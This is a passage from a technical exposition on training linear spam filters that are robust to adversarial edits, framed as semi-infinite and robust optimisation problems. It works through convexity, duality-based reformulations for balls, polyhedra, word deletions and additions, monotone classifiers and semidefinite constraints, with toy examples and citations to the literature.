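A problem like this, with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints, is called a semi-infinite program. In their survey *Semi-infinite programming*, López and Still (2005) credit the name to papers that Charnes, Cooper and Kortanek published in 1962. The subject goes back to Chebyshev approximation, which looks for a simple function that stays as close as possible to a given function over an interval. Each point of the interval adds a constraint, just as each version of the message does in the spam problem.

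Constraints that must hold "for every" value in a set are also standard in robust optimisation, which deals with problems whose data are uncertain. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes how the decision-maker specifies a set of possible data, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the best decision that satisfies the constraints for all of them. The resulting problem is called the robust counterpart of the original. For the spam filter, the original problem is ordinary SVM training, and the uncertainty set for each spam is its reachable region. The data vary because a spammer alters them rather than through measurement error, but the mathematics is the same.

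Bertsimas and colleagues also note that each constraint can have its own uncertainty set without loss of generality. Suppose a spammer can add the word "meeting" only three times in total across two spams. If the constraints are strict, this shared limit is no easier for the designer than a limit of three for each spam, because the spammer may add all three to either message and the filter has to catch both.

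Working with sets can also be faster than working with probabilities. Bertsimas and colleagues compared the two on a portfolio problem with ten risky assets and 300 past market returns. Eight instances of the exact probabilistic model took about 5.2 hours to solve, while 600 instances of three robust models took just under ten minutes. Two of the robust models came close to the exact answers, and the third gave more conservative ones. Although the result comes from finance, it gives a filter designer a practical reason to consider a worst-case rule even if she could estimate how likely each of the spammer's moves is.

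### One inequality on the lowest score

As with the original rule, only the lowest-scoring version matters, so the whole family of constraints for one spam is equivalent to

min over z in R(x) of (w·z + b) ≥ 1.

Each spam message now has only one constraint, but the difficulty is now in the worst-case search needed to evaluate its left-hand side. This search has to find the reachable version of the message with the lowest score under the current filter.

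To check a filter against a finite list of versions, we can compute each score and look for one below 1. To check it against a continuous region, we have to find the global minimum score, since a local minimum doesn't rule out a lower score elsewhere in the region. López and Still consider this the main reason semi-infinite programs are harder than finite ones. They conclude that even semi-infinite programs with a linear objective and linear constraints can't be expected to be solvable in polynomial time in general, although some special classes can.

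A linear filter's score is a simple function of the feature vector, so any difficulty in the search comes from the shape of R(x). Dalvi and colleagues met this kind of difficulty when they gave each change its own cost, which made finding the spammer's best move a knapsack problem.

### Why the worst-case loss is convex

With a linear filter, taking the maximum over a complicated region doesn't create local minima in which a solver could get stuck. Teo and colleagues prove, for a more general loss, that the worst case is convex whatever the set of alterations. For the hinge loss, let L(w, b) be the worst-case loss of a spam x, meaning the supremum (least upper bound) of the losses over R(x), in case no version has the largest loss.

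The proof is short. Fix one version z and write ℓ_z(w, b) for its hinge loss. The expression 1 − (w·z + b) is linear in w and b apart from a constant, and the larger of two such expressions is convex, so ℓ_z is convex. Now take two filters, f and g, and mix their weights and constants in proportions λ and 1 − λ. For every z,

ℓ_z(λf + (1 − λ)g) ≤ λℓ_z(f) + (1 − λ)ℓ_z(g) ≤ λL(f) + (1 − λ)L(g).

The first step holds because ℓ_z is convex, and the second because no version has a loss above the worst case. The right-hand side doesn't depend on z, so it is also an upper bound on the supremum of the left-hand side over z. That supremum is L(λf + (1 − λ)g), so L is convex.

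For example, suppose we average the old toy filter, with w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −2, and a second filter, with w = (1, 1, 1) and b = −4. On the versions (1, 2, t), the first has a worst-case loss of 2, at t = 3. The second scores them t − 1, so its worst case is t = 0, also with a loss of 2. The average has w = (1.5, 1, 0) and b = −3. Its weight on "meeting" is 0, so it scores every version 0.5 and its worst-case loss is 0.5.

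The proof holds whatever the shape of R(x), which could be, for example, a ball, a set of scattered points or a list of whole-number vectors. Summing the losses over all messages and adding ½‖w‖² keeps the problem convex.

Convexity alone doesn't make the problem tractable. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the robust counterpart of an arbitrary convex problem is intractable in general. They explain that tractability mostly requires a convex set of acceptable decisions and an efficient test that either accepts a proposed decision or finds a constraint it violates. For a spam filter, this test is the worst-case search. The proof shows that the set is convex for any region the designer chooses, but whether the search is efficient depends on the region.

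The proof also needs the score to be linear in w and b, so it does not cover neural networks, but the semi-infinite form is still useful for them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues studied adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail, in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021). They used duality theory for non-convex problems to show that adversarial training is equivalent to a statistical problem over probability distributions of alterations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this theory as a foundation for gradient-based attacks and as a way to reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs that robust training causes.

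### A segment has two endpoints, but a ball has no corners

Sometimes most of the infinitely many constraints are redundant. The score of (1, 2, t) is w₁ + 2w₂ + b + tw₃, which is a straight line in t. On the interval from 0 to 3, a straight line has its lowest value at one end, at t = 3 if w₃ is negative and at t = 0 if it is positive. The designer doesn't need to know which, because she can include both:

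w₁ + 2w₂ + b ≥ 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + b ≥ 1.

These two inequalities imply all the others because every version in between is a weighted average of the two endpoints. The same argument works for any region with flat sides and finitely many corners, although the number of corners may be huge.

A Euclidean (ℓ2) ball is different. The spammer lowers the score fastest by moving directly against w, so the lowest score in a ball of radius r around x is w·x + b − r‖w‖. If s = w·x + b − 1 is the amount by which the original message's score exceeds 1, the requirement becomes

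r‖w‖ ≤ s.

Take a filter with two features and let r = 1. For a given s, the acceptable pairs (w₁, w₂) fill a disc of radius s. As s increases from 0, the discs grow, and stacked on top of each other they form a cone with a round side. Each version on the edge of the ball contributes one linear constraint, whose boundary touches the disc at a single point. A finite list of such constraints leaves a polygon around the disc, and its corners always stick out. No finite list therefore describes the cone exactly. (With only one feature, the ball is a segment, and two constraints are enough.)

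A filter at one of these corners can let spam through. Suppose the spam is (2, 5) and the designer lists only the four versions (1, 5), (3, 5), (2, 4) and (2, 6). The filter with w = (3, 3) and b = −17 gives all four a score of at least 1. But the version (1.293, 4.293), which is also at distance 1 from the original, scores about −0.24 and gets through.

A longer list soon makes the error small in two dimensions, but making it small gets much harder with many features. If the designer lists the two extreme versions along each of d axes, her constraints still allow w = (s, …, s), whose length is √d times the limit. With 290,000 features, its length is about 540 times the limit.

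But solvers can handle the round cone directly. López and Still go in the opposite direction, writing a cone constraint as infinitely many linear ones, and they list second-order cone programs, which have cone constraints, among the classes that can be solved in polynomial time. A problem with infinitely many constraints is therefore not necessarily hard.

### Finitely many constraints fix the answer

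No finite list of constraints describes all the acceptable filters, but a short list can be enough to determine the best filter. *Semi-infinite programming, duality, discretization and optimality conditions* (Shapiro, 2008) presents a theorem due to Levin about convex semi-infinite programs with n variables and a finite optimal value. The theorem requires that the constraints vary continuously over a closed and bounded set, and that for any n + 1 of them, some point satisfies them all with room to spare. Under these conditions, some set of at most n constraints gives the same optimal value as the full set.

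The spam problem has d + 1 variables. If its regions are closed and bounded and some filter satisfies all the constraints, the condition about room to spare also holds, because doubling that filter's w and b raises the score of every spam version to at least 2 and lowers the score of every ham message to at most −2. So at most d + 1 constraints (four for the toy filter) determine the optimal value. They also determine the weights, because only one w can attain the minimum of ½‖w‖².

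An example from López and Still shows what can go wrong without such a condition. The task is to make x₂ as small as possible, subject to x₂ ≥ −1 and t²x₁ + tx₂ ≥ 0 for every t between 0 and 1. For positive t, dividing the second constraint by t gives tx₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and letting t approach 0 shows that x₂ can't be negative. The optimal value is therefore 0. Now choose any finite list of values of t, and let t₀ be the smallest positive one. Setting x₁ = 1/t₀ and x₂ = −1 satisfies every constraint on the list, so the optimal value of the finite problem is −1, however long the list is. This gap arises because the constraint at t = 0 is 0 ≥ 0, which no choice of x₁ and x₂ can satisfy strictly.

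Even when the theorem applies, the designer can't write down the decisive constraints before training. For the earlier spam at (2, 5), with a ball of radius 1 and a single ham at (5, 9), the best filter has w = (−0.3, −0.4) and b = 4.1. The constraints that determine it are those for the ham and for (2.6, 5.8), the point of the ball closest to the ham. If the ham is at (5, 1) instead, the closest point is (2.6, 4.2), and its constraint becomes the decisive one for the spam. If the designer had listed only (2.6, 4.2) and the ham was at (5, 9), the resulting filter would score some version in the ball as low as 0.46, below the required 1.

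The lowest-scoring version of a spam is easy to find when there is only one spam and one ham. With thousands of messages, the lowest-scoring version of each spam depends on the direction of w, and w depends on all the messages together, so the designer would need the finished filter to know which constraints to train it on. Algorithms avoid this circularity by adding constraints as they run. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021) gives two such algorithms that reach any chosen precision after finitely many steps.

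### Finite can be just as bad

If a designer allows only whole-word deletions, the number of constraints is finite. Each shortened version of the message gives one linear constraint, so the training problem is an ordinary quadratic program, which standard software solves routinely. But the list of constraints is still far too long to go through, as it was with ten deletions from a 200-word message. Teo and colleagues got their best results for the deletion model with a limit of 14 words, and a message with 100 different words has about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ versions with exactly 14 of them missing.

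Finding the worst version, however, takes almost no time. The worst deletion removes the words that add most to the score, so a program only has to sort 100 numbers. For their more general model, in which the spammer scales up to K counts, Teo and colleagues give a search whose running time is proportional to d log d, even though the spammer can then produce infinitely many versions. Training depends on how quickly a program can find the worst version, which has little to do with how many versions there are.

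### One slack variable per message

The strict problem has no solution if a training ham lies inside a spam's region. To allow for such conflicts, the designer gives each message a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which it may miss its target, and charges for it:

minimise over w, b and ξ: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to w·z + b ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every z in R(xᵢ) and every spam xᵢ,
w·xⱼ + b ≤ −1 + ξⱼ for every ham xⱼ,
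and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every message.

All versions of a spam message share one slack variable, ξᵢ, which must be large enough for the version that falls furthest short of the margin. Minimisation makes it no larger than that, so at the optimum ξᵢ equals the worst-case hinge loss. The soft problem is therefore the same as minimising the sum of worst-case losses.

Giving every version its own slack variable would be a mistake, because the number of variables would also be infinite and the total penalty would depend on how finely the designer divides the region. Under the old toy filter, the versions with t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have losses of 0, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3. If she also includes the half steps, the sum rises to 5, even though the largest loss the spammer can cause is still 2.

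Setting w and b to 0 and every slack variable to 2 satisfies all the constraints of the soft problem with room to spare, so Levin's theorem applies whenever the regions are closed and bounded. The slack variables now add to the number of variables, though. In their spam experiment, Teo and colleagues trained on 4,000 emails with 206,908 features. With one slack variable per email and one constant b, that makes 210,909 variables, so at most 210,909 constraints determine the optimal value.

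### When the region depends on the filter

So far R(x) has stayed the same whatever filter the designer chooses, but it may change if the spammer reacts to the filter. Suppose he adds the word "meeting" up to three times, but only if each addition lowers the score by at least half a point. Then R(x) is (1, 2, t) with t from 0 to 3 for some filters and only the original message for others. When the set of constraints depends on the variables, López and Still call the problem a generalised semi-infinite program.

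The convexity proof no longer works, because it compares the two filters and their mixture on the same set of versions. Consider one filter that scores the original spam 1 and gives "meeting" a weight of −0.4. At that weight, the spammer doesn't find the word worth adding, so the score stays at 1 and the filter is acceptable. A second filter scores the original 2.8 and gives "meeting" a weight of −0.6. The spammer adds the word three times, which lowers the score to 1, so this filter is acceptable too. Their average scores the original 1.9 and gives "meeting" a weight of −0.5. That weight is just enough for him to add the word three times, which lowers the score to 0.4 and breaks the requirement.

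López and Still show how to rewrite the generalised problem as a bilevel program, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The designer chooses the filter, the spammer chooses the lowest-scoring version available under that filter, and the designer's constraint applies to that version. The two forms differ when a filter leaves the spammer no version worth sending. The generalised program then places no constraint on the filter, but the bilevel program rejects it because the spammer has nothing to choose.

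The general problem is also much harder to solve. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2016) considers linear programs whose uncertainty sets have flat sides. Their robust counterparts are tractable when the sets are fixed. If the sides can shift in proportion to the decision, the problem becomes NP-complete, because it can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical clauses. In *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) classify a wide range of robust problems and find that decision-dependent sets can introduce quadratic constraints. These constraints put some problems in classes thought to be harder than NP and make others undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

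A designer can avoid this by using a fixed region that contains everything the spammer might do under any filter. In the example, she would always allow for up to three added copies of "meeting". The problem is again an ordinary convex semi-infinite program, and the guarantee still holds, but she has to reject some filters that would have worked. The first filter, with a weight of −0.4, would give the version with three added copies a score of −0.2, so the fixed region rules out that filter even though this spammer would never have sent that version.

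## Regions whose constraints reduce to a finite problem

A filter satisfies all the constraints for a spam message if the lowest score in the reachable region is high enough. A designer who has a formula for that lowest score can use it in the training problem in place of the infinitely many constraints. For linear filters, such formulas exist for most of the regions researchers have proposed.

To find one, write each reachable version as x + δ, where δ lists the spammer's changes to the feature values. The version scores w·x + b + w·δ, so the spammer can lower the score by at most

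h(w) = max over all allowed δ of (−w·δ).

If h(w), the largest drop, is finite, the constraints for spam xᵢ become a single inequality,

w·xᵢ + b − hᵢ(w) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is the message's slack variable. The largest drops for independent kinds of edits add up. A spammer who can lower a score by 3 by adding words and by 2 by deleting words can lower it by 5 if neither kind of edit limits the other. The designer can therefore work out each kind separately.

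### Balls and ellipsoids

Suppose a filter has weights w = (3, 4) and the spammer can move a message a distance of at most 1. The largest drop in the message's score depends on how the designer measures distance.

| Distance | Spammer's best change | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| Largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞) | (−1, −1) | 7 |
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | (0, −1) | 4 |

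With a Euclidean limit, the spammer moves in the direction opposite to w. With an ℓ∞ limit, he can lower both features by one unit each. With an ℓ1 limit, he has one unit in total and uses it all on the feature with the larger weight.

For any norm, the largest drop in a ball of radius r is r‖w‖*, where

‖w‖* = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

is the dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, which leads to the round cone from the previous section. The dual of ℓ∞ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the dual of ℓ1 is the largest absolute weight. Both of these give linear constraints. For an ℓ1 ball, the designer adds one variable q, requires q ≥ wⱼ and q ≥ −wⱼ for every feature, and writes the constraint for each spam as w·xᵢ + b − rq ≥ 1 − ξᵢ. For an ℓ∞ ball, she needs one such variable per feature and subtracts r times their sum.

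If changing word j by one unit uses aⱼ of the spammer's budget B, the largest possible drop in the score is B times the largest ratio |wⱼ|/aⱼ. Lowd and Meek's attacker looks for the same ratio when he chooses which feature to change. For the toy filter with w = (2, 1, −1), a = (4, 1, 1) and B = 3, the largest ratio is 1, so the score of the spam (1, 2, 0) can fall from 2 to −1.

The choice of norm also affects which filter training produces. Against an ℓ1 attacker, only the largest weight affects the drop in score, so a filter can spread its weight over many words without making the drop larger. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, every weight adds to the drop, which favours filters that use few words. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, argue for spreading the weight when an attacker can corrupt some of the features. In their extreme example,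 one feature always equals the correct label. An ordinary SVM would probably put most of its weight on that feature, and the attacker would only have to corrupt that one. To prevent this, they cap the size of every weight.

An ellipsoid can describe a spammer who changes some words more freely than others. In symbols, R(x) = {x + Mu : ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1}, where the matrix M stretches and rotates the unit ball. Since w·(Mu) = (Mᵀw)·u, the largest drop is the Euclidean length of Mᵀw. For w = (3, 4) and an ellipse that extends 2 units along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, that length is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3. M can also describe words whose counts rise and fall together. Each spam message then contributes one second-order cone constraint,

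‖Mᵢᵀw‖₂ ≤ w·xᵢ + b − 1 + ξᵢ,

and standard solvers can handle thousands of these.

Balls and ellipsoids both allow negative word counts, which no message can have. Suppose a filter has the weights (2, 1, 0) and the spammer can change five words in the spam (1, 2, 0). The formula for the ℓ1 ball gives a drop of 10 in the score, so the designer would train the filter against an attack that removes "viagra" five times from a message that contains it once. The spammer can actually remove only one "viagra" and two "free"s, for a drop of 4.

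### Regions with flat sides

She can avoid this by adding the inequality x′ⱼ ≥ 0 for each word. A region defined by finitely many linear inequalities is a polyhedron, written R(x) = {z : Az ≤ c} with one row of A per inequality. The lowest score over a polyhedron usually has no simple formula, but linear programming duality gives an equally useful result.

Choose a number λₖ ≥ 0 for each inequality, so that Aᵀλ = −w. Then every z in the region satisfies

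w·z = −λ·(Az) ≥ −λ·c,

so b − λ·c is a lower bound on all the scores in the region. Duality guarantees that the best choice of λ makes this bound equal to the lowest score, provided that the region isn't empty and its scores have a minimum. The infinitely many constraints therefore hold exactly when some λ satisfies

b − c·λ ≥ 1 − ξ, Aᵀλ = −w and λ ≥ 0.

All of this is linear in w, b, λ and ξ. The requirement on every z has become a requirement that one λ exists, so a solver can look for λ and the filter at the same time. In 2002, Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik used this kind of argument to build expert knowledge into SVMs. Their "knowledge sets" are polyhedra that an expert assigns to one class, and they don't have to surround any training example.

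The result is especially compact for a spammer who can add up to m words. Let q be a variable with q ≥ 0 and q ≥ −wⱼ for every word. An added word lowers the score by at most q, so m of them lower it by at most mq, and the constraint for each spam is

w·xᵢ + b − mq ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

The same q works for every message, so protecting the whole training set against added words takes only one extra variable, plus one simple inequality for each word in the vocabulary. For the toy filter, q is 1 because "meeting" has a weight of −1. With m = 3, the lowest score is 2 − 3 = −1, as before.

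### Why gaps in a region don't matter

A weighted average of two messages can't score lower than both of them under a linear filter. Adding every weighted average of points in the region, which turns the region into its convex hull, therefore doesn't change the lowest score. A region can have holes or consist of scattered points without making the problem harder, as long as its hull has a short description.

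The two endpoints of the segment in the previous section put the same constraints on a linear filter as the whole segment. Similarly, if a spammer can add up to m words in total, and m is a whole number, allowing fractions of a word doesn't change the constraints on a linear filter. The corners of the region with fractions allowed are the original message and the versions with m copies of a single word added, all of which he can actually send. Fractions can matter for a non-linear filter, which could block both ends of a segment and pass the middle.

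Substitution lists also have a simple description. Suppose the spammer can replace any occurrence of a word with any word on that word's list. He does best by always using the option with the lowest weight. If pⱼ is the lowest weight among word j and its replacements, the lowest score he can reach is p·x + b. The designer makes each pⱼ a variable, requires pⱼ ≤ wₖ for every word k on j's list (including j itself), and uses p instead of w in the spam constraints, which avoids a separate constraint for each possible message.

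In the toy filter, "v1agra" and "complimentary" are outside the vocabulary, so they have a weight of 0. If the spammer can freely substitute them for "viagra" and "free", the lowest score reachable from (1, 2, 0) is −2. The designer can raise it back to 2 by adding the two words to the vocabulary and giving them the same weights as the words they replace.

### Deleting K words

Word j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the score, so a spammer who deletes it lowers the score by that amount. If three words contribute 5, 3 and 1 and the spammer can delete K = 2 of them, he deletes the first two and the score falls by 8.

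Globerson and Roweis turn this choice into a linear program. Let αⱼ be 1 if the spammer deletes word j and 0 if he keeps it. The largest drop is

max Σⱼ αⱼwⱼxⱼ subject to Σⱼ αⱼ = K,

and the result doesn't change if each αⱼ can be any number between 0 and 1. The corners of this larger region are still whole-number choices, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner.

This is not yet a problem that a quadratic programming solver can handle, because it multiplies two unknowns, α and w, and the designer wants to minimise while the spammer maximises. Globerson and Roweis use duality to turn the spammer's maximum into a minimum:

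min Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ subject to z + vⱼ ≥ wⱼxⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

We can think of z as a fixed amount set aside for each deletion and vⱼ as an extra amount for word j. Together, these amounts must cover whatever the spammer removes. In the example with contributions of 5, 3 and 1, setting z = 3 requires an extra 2 for the first word, for a total of 2·3 + 2 = 8. Setting z = 2 requires extras of 3 and 1 for the first two words, which also gives 8. Setting z = 4 gives 2·4 + 1 = 9, which is safe but higher than necessary.

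Now everything is a minimisation, so a solver can choose the charges together with the filter. If only spam changes, the training problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to w·xᵢ + b − Kzᵢ − Σⱼ vᵢⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every spam xᵢ,
zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ wⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every spam xᵢ and word j,
w·xᵢ + b ≤ −1 + ξᵢ for every ham xᵢ,
and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every message.

This is an ordinary quadratic program. Globerson and Roweis also let the opponent delete features from ham, which adds similar variables for each ham message. Their opponent chooses deletions separately for each message. The program therefore also covers an opponent who must delete the same words from every message, but it is more pessimistic than that case requires.

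The paper's text allows up to K deletions, but its formula requires exactly K. The difference matters when reaching K means making deletions that raise the spam score. With contributions of 5, −1 and −2 and K = 2, the spammer does best by deleting only the first word, which lowers the score by 5. The formula includes a second deletion, so it gives a drop of only 4 and leaves the filter with too little protection. Requiring z ≥ 0 fixes this. The problem rarely comes up with word counts from a large vocabulary, because the spammer can use his remaining deletions on words that don't occur in the message.

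With n messages and d features, the program has on the order of nd variables, compared with n + d for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand messages and a thousand features. In a later chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis note that each step of a standard interior-point solver needs memory that grows with the square of nd and time that grows with its cube.

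For email, the designer can make the program much smaller. If z ≥ 0, a word that doesn't occur in a message never needs a surcharge, so she can leave out its variable. With a training set of 4,000 emails and 206,908 features, the size Teo and colleagues used, the full program would have about 828 million surcharges. If each email contains 100 different words, only 400,000 remain.

The solution also differs from that of an ordinary SVM, whose weight vector is a weighted sum of training messages. Here, each message in the sum has some of its words partly deleted. That makes it hard to use kernels, the standard way to turn an SVM into a non-linear classifier, because deleting features changes the kernel. Globerson and Roweis leave this as an open problem.

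### When some words cost more to delete

Counting deletions treats all words as equally easy to remove. Dekel and colleagues instead give each feature j a value vⱼ, which reflects how important it is to the classification task, and let the opponent delete any set of features worth at most N in total. The remaining features are then worth at least P, the value of all features minus N. For every set J of features that he might leave in a spam message x, they require

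b + Σⱼ∈J wⱼxⱼ ≥ V(J)/P − ξ,

where V(J) is the value of the set. The target is higher if more features remain. With ten features worth 1 each and N = 2, an intact message has to score 1.25, but a message that has lost two features only has to score 1. (For ham, the signs on the left are reversed.) Dekel and colleagues cap every weight at a constant C instead of penalising ‖w‖², so the training problem is a linear program. Its number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of features.

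To shrink it, they ask which remaining set comes closest to breaking the requirement. For a fixed filter, finding that set is an integer program similar to the knapsack problem: choose τⱼ = 1 for each feature that stays and 0 for each one that goes, so as to minimise

b + Σⱼ τⱼ(wⱼxⱼ − vⱼ/P) subject to Σⱼ τⱼvⱼ ≥ P.

They then let each τⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and use duality as Globerson and Roweis do. This gives a linear program whose numbers of variables and constraints are both proportional to the number of messages times the number of features.

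If every value vⱼ is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, the smaller program is an exact replacement. Otherwise it is a relaxation, because it also guards against an opponent who can delete part of a feature. Leaving aside the changing target, suppose two words each have value 2 and contribute 4 to the score, and N = 3. The real opponent can delete only one of them, lowering the score by 4, but the relaxed opponent can delete one and a half, lowering it by 6. The resulting filter still satisfies all the original constraints, but its loss may be higher than necessary.

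Dekel and colleagues prove that the optimal average loss rises by at most C if no message vector is longer than 1. This is because the spammer's relaxed problem always has a solution with at most one partly deleted feature, and one feature can't contribute more than C to the score.

Standard solvers were too slow for the smaller program, so Dekel and colleagues wrote their own. In practice, its running time grows in proportion to the number of messages times the square of the number of features, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for 4,000 emails and 206,908 features. They developed a second algorithm because large datasets required so much computation.

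They also show that a filter trained against deletions can withstand some random corruption. In this model, all features lie between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero, and the opponent chooses N features to be replaced by random noise with the same range and mean. If a filter would still score a message correctly by a margin of C√(2N ln(1/ε)) after the worst deletion, the noise causes a mistake with probability at most ε. For N = 10 and ε = 0.01, the margin is about 9.6C. It grows only with the square root of N because random changes in different directions mostly cancel out. The result doesn't protect against a spammer who inserts words known to lower the score, because those words aren't random noise.

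### Moving spam towards ham

Zhou and colleagues propose two models in which each feature has its own range. In both, only spam moves, as in the conservative labelling rule, because their formula multiplies each displacement by ½(1 + y), which is 1 for spam and 0 for ham.

In the free-range model, the spammer can move each feature a fraction C_f of the way to its lowest or highest valid value. He lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight. If the valid range for each word in the toy example is 0 to 4, the largest drop for the spam (1, 2, 0) is

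C_f · (2·1 + 1·2 + 1·4) = 8C_f.

At C_f = 0.25, the score falls from 2 to 0. At C_f = 1, the spammer can send (0, 0, 4), which scores −6.

To make the drop linear, Zhou and colleagues write w as the difference of two non-negative vectors, one for the positive weights and one for the negative. This gives another quadratic program. They use a separate pair of vectors for each message, but one pair is enough for the whole training set because w is the same for every message.

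The most aggressive setting, C_f = 1, is useless as a strict rule. Every spam then has the same region, which contains every message within the valid ranges, so a filter that satisfies the rule would have to block all of them, including the ham. Zhou and colleagues warn that training against the free-range model makes the filter too "paranoid" when attacks are mild.

Their restrained model therefore gives the spammer a target xᵗ, such as the average ham message, and lets him move only part of the way towards it. For feature j, he can cover at most the fraction

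C_ξ · (1 − C_δ |xᵗⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |xᵗⱼ|))

of the distance. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. C_ξ limits all the movements, and C_δ reduces the movement most where the spam and the target differ most, since a large change may spoil the sales pitch. Let the target be (0, 1, 3), with C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5. The spammer can then move (1, 2, 0) to about (0.5, 1.17, 1.5), which lowers its score to about −1.33.

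The region is still a box, so training is again a quadratic program. With word counts, however, the ratio in the formula is always 1 for a word missing from the spam, no matter how often the word occurs in the target. At C_δ = 1, the spammer then can't add any new words, although adding innocent words is one of the oldest ways to evade a filter. A designer who uses this model for word counts should keep C_δ well below 1.

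### Adding words without limit

If the spammer can add as many words as he likes, the constraints for a spam message hold exactly when the original message satisfies its own constraint and no word he can add has a negative weight.

If none of these weights is negative, adding words can't lower the score, so the original message is the worst version. If one of them is negative, say −0.01, the spammer can repeat that word until the score is as low as he wants. No finite slack variable can offset this, so the weights must be nonnegative even in the soft version of the problem. This assumes that the filter counts repeated words. If it only records whether a word is present, a negative weight can lower the score only once, and the designer may be able to tolerate it.

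For the toy spam (1, 2, 0), the filter with w = (6, 4, 0) and b = −13 satisfies the condition. The spam scores 1 however many times the spammer adds "meeting", and the three hams (0, 3, 1), (2, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) score −1, −1 and −9. But no filter that satisfies the condition can pass a ham such as (1, 2, 10), because the spammer could turn his message into it. The filter from the previous section with w = (14, 8, −2) and b = −23, which guards against up to three added words, scores this ham −13 and lets it through. A filter that protects against unlimited additions must also block the email when a user forwards a known spam to a colleague with a page of comments, since that email contains every word of the original.

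A classifier is monotone if raising a feature can never change its output from spam to ham. Linear filters with no negative weights are monotone, and so are some non-linear classifiers. If the spammer can only add words, a monotone classifier that labels the original message as spam also labels every altered version as spam, so only the original has to be checked. This is one of the few cases in which the infinite set of constraints becomes easy to handle without a linear score.

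Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used this idea to detect malicious programs. They examined 13 categories of features to determine which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. For example, removing a digital signature from a program is easy, but getting a trusted company to sign malware is hard. They kept eight categories and dropped others, such as network addresses, which attackers can change at will. They then trained and tested monotone decision trees on more than a million programs in all. The classifier detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. This detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier that used all the features, a difference they call the cost of security.

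A monotonic spam filter would have to give up some evidence in favour of ham. Words such as "meeting" could no longer lower a score, although they are useful evidence and naive Bayes gives them negative weights. Part of this loss may be avoidable. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started with a neural network that has no negative weights, then loosened the restriction to regain some accuracy. The designer can also allow negative weights for features that the spammer can't add, such as a history of replies between the sender and the recipient.

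Microsoft points out that attackers can still evade monotone classifiers by removing malicious features. This is harder in malware, where removing a function may break the program, than in spam, where readers still understand "Viagra" when it is written "V1agra". Because the drops from independent edits add up, the designer can defend against both additions and deletions by requiring non-negative weights to cover added words and using Globerson and Roweis's charges to cover up to K deletions. The combined problem is still a quadratic program.

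### Curved paths

Sometimes a single setting controls all the changes to a message, so the reachable versions lie on a curve. Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semi-Definite Programming Machines*, consider curves on which each feature is a polynomial in a parameter θ. Their main example is an image that rotates slightly, with θ as the angle. A linear score along such a curve is also a polynomial in θ, with coefficients linear in w and b.

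Suppose the score exceeds the required 1 by

p(θ) = c₀ + c₁θ + c₂θ².

This is non-negative for every θ exactly when the matrix

[ c₀, c₁/2 ; c₁/2, c₂ ]

is positive semidefinite. For a matrix of this size, that means c₀ ≥ 0, c₂ ≥ 0 and 4c₀c₂ ≥ c₁². For polynomials of higher even degree, the condition is that p is a sum of squares, which requires a larger positive semidefinite matrix. Problems with such constraints are called semidefinite programs, and solvers can find their solutions to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time under standard conditions.

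Checking only the two ends of a curve can miss a violation between them. If p(θ) = 1 − 3θ + 2θ², the score is high enough at θ = 0 and at θ = 1, but p(0.75) is −0.125. The matrix condition fails for this polynomial because 4·1·2 is less than 3². If the spammer can only reach values of θ between 0 and 1, the condition is instead that, for some k ≥ 0, the polynomial p(θ) − kθ(1 − θ) is non-negative everywhere.

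Only a few points on the curves determine the final classifier. Graepel and Herbrich call them virtual support vectors, because they play the role of the training examples that determine an ordinary SVM. They also discuss curves with more than one parameter, for which the matrix condition may reject some safe filters because a non-negative polynomial in several parameters is not always a sum of squares.

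A semidefinite program is a linear program with infinitely many constraints, as Graepel, Herbrich and colleagues (2003) observe in *Semidefinite Programming by Perceptron Learning*. A solver can handle these constraints by exploiting their structure. For spam, the harder part is finding a curve that realistically describes how a message can change, because rewriting a message changes its word counts less predictably than rotating an image changes its pixels.

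### What an ordinary SVM already protects against

The penalty on ‖w‖ in an ordinary SVM resembles the largest drop for a Euclidean ball, r‖w‖. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that under certain conditions they are the same thing. Suppose an opponent can move every training message, spam or ham, but the distances he moves them add up to at most c. If no linear filter separates the training spam from the training ham, then for every filter

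(largest total hinge loss he can cause) = c‖w‖ + (total hinge loss on the original messages).

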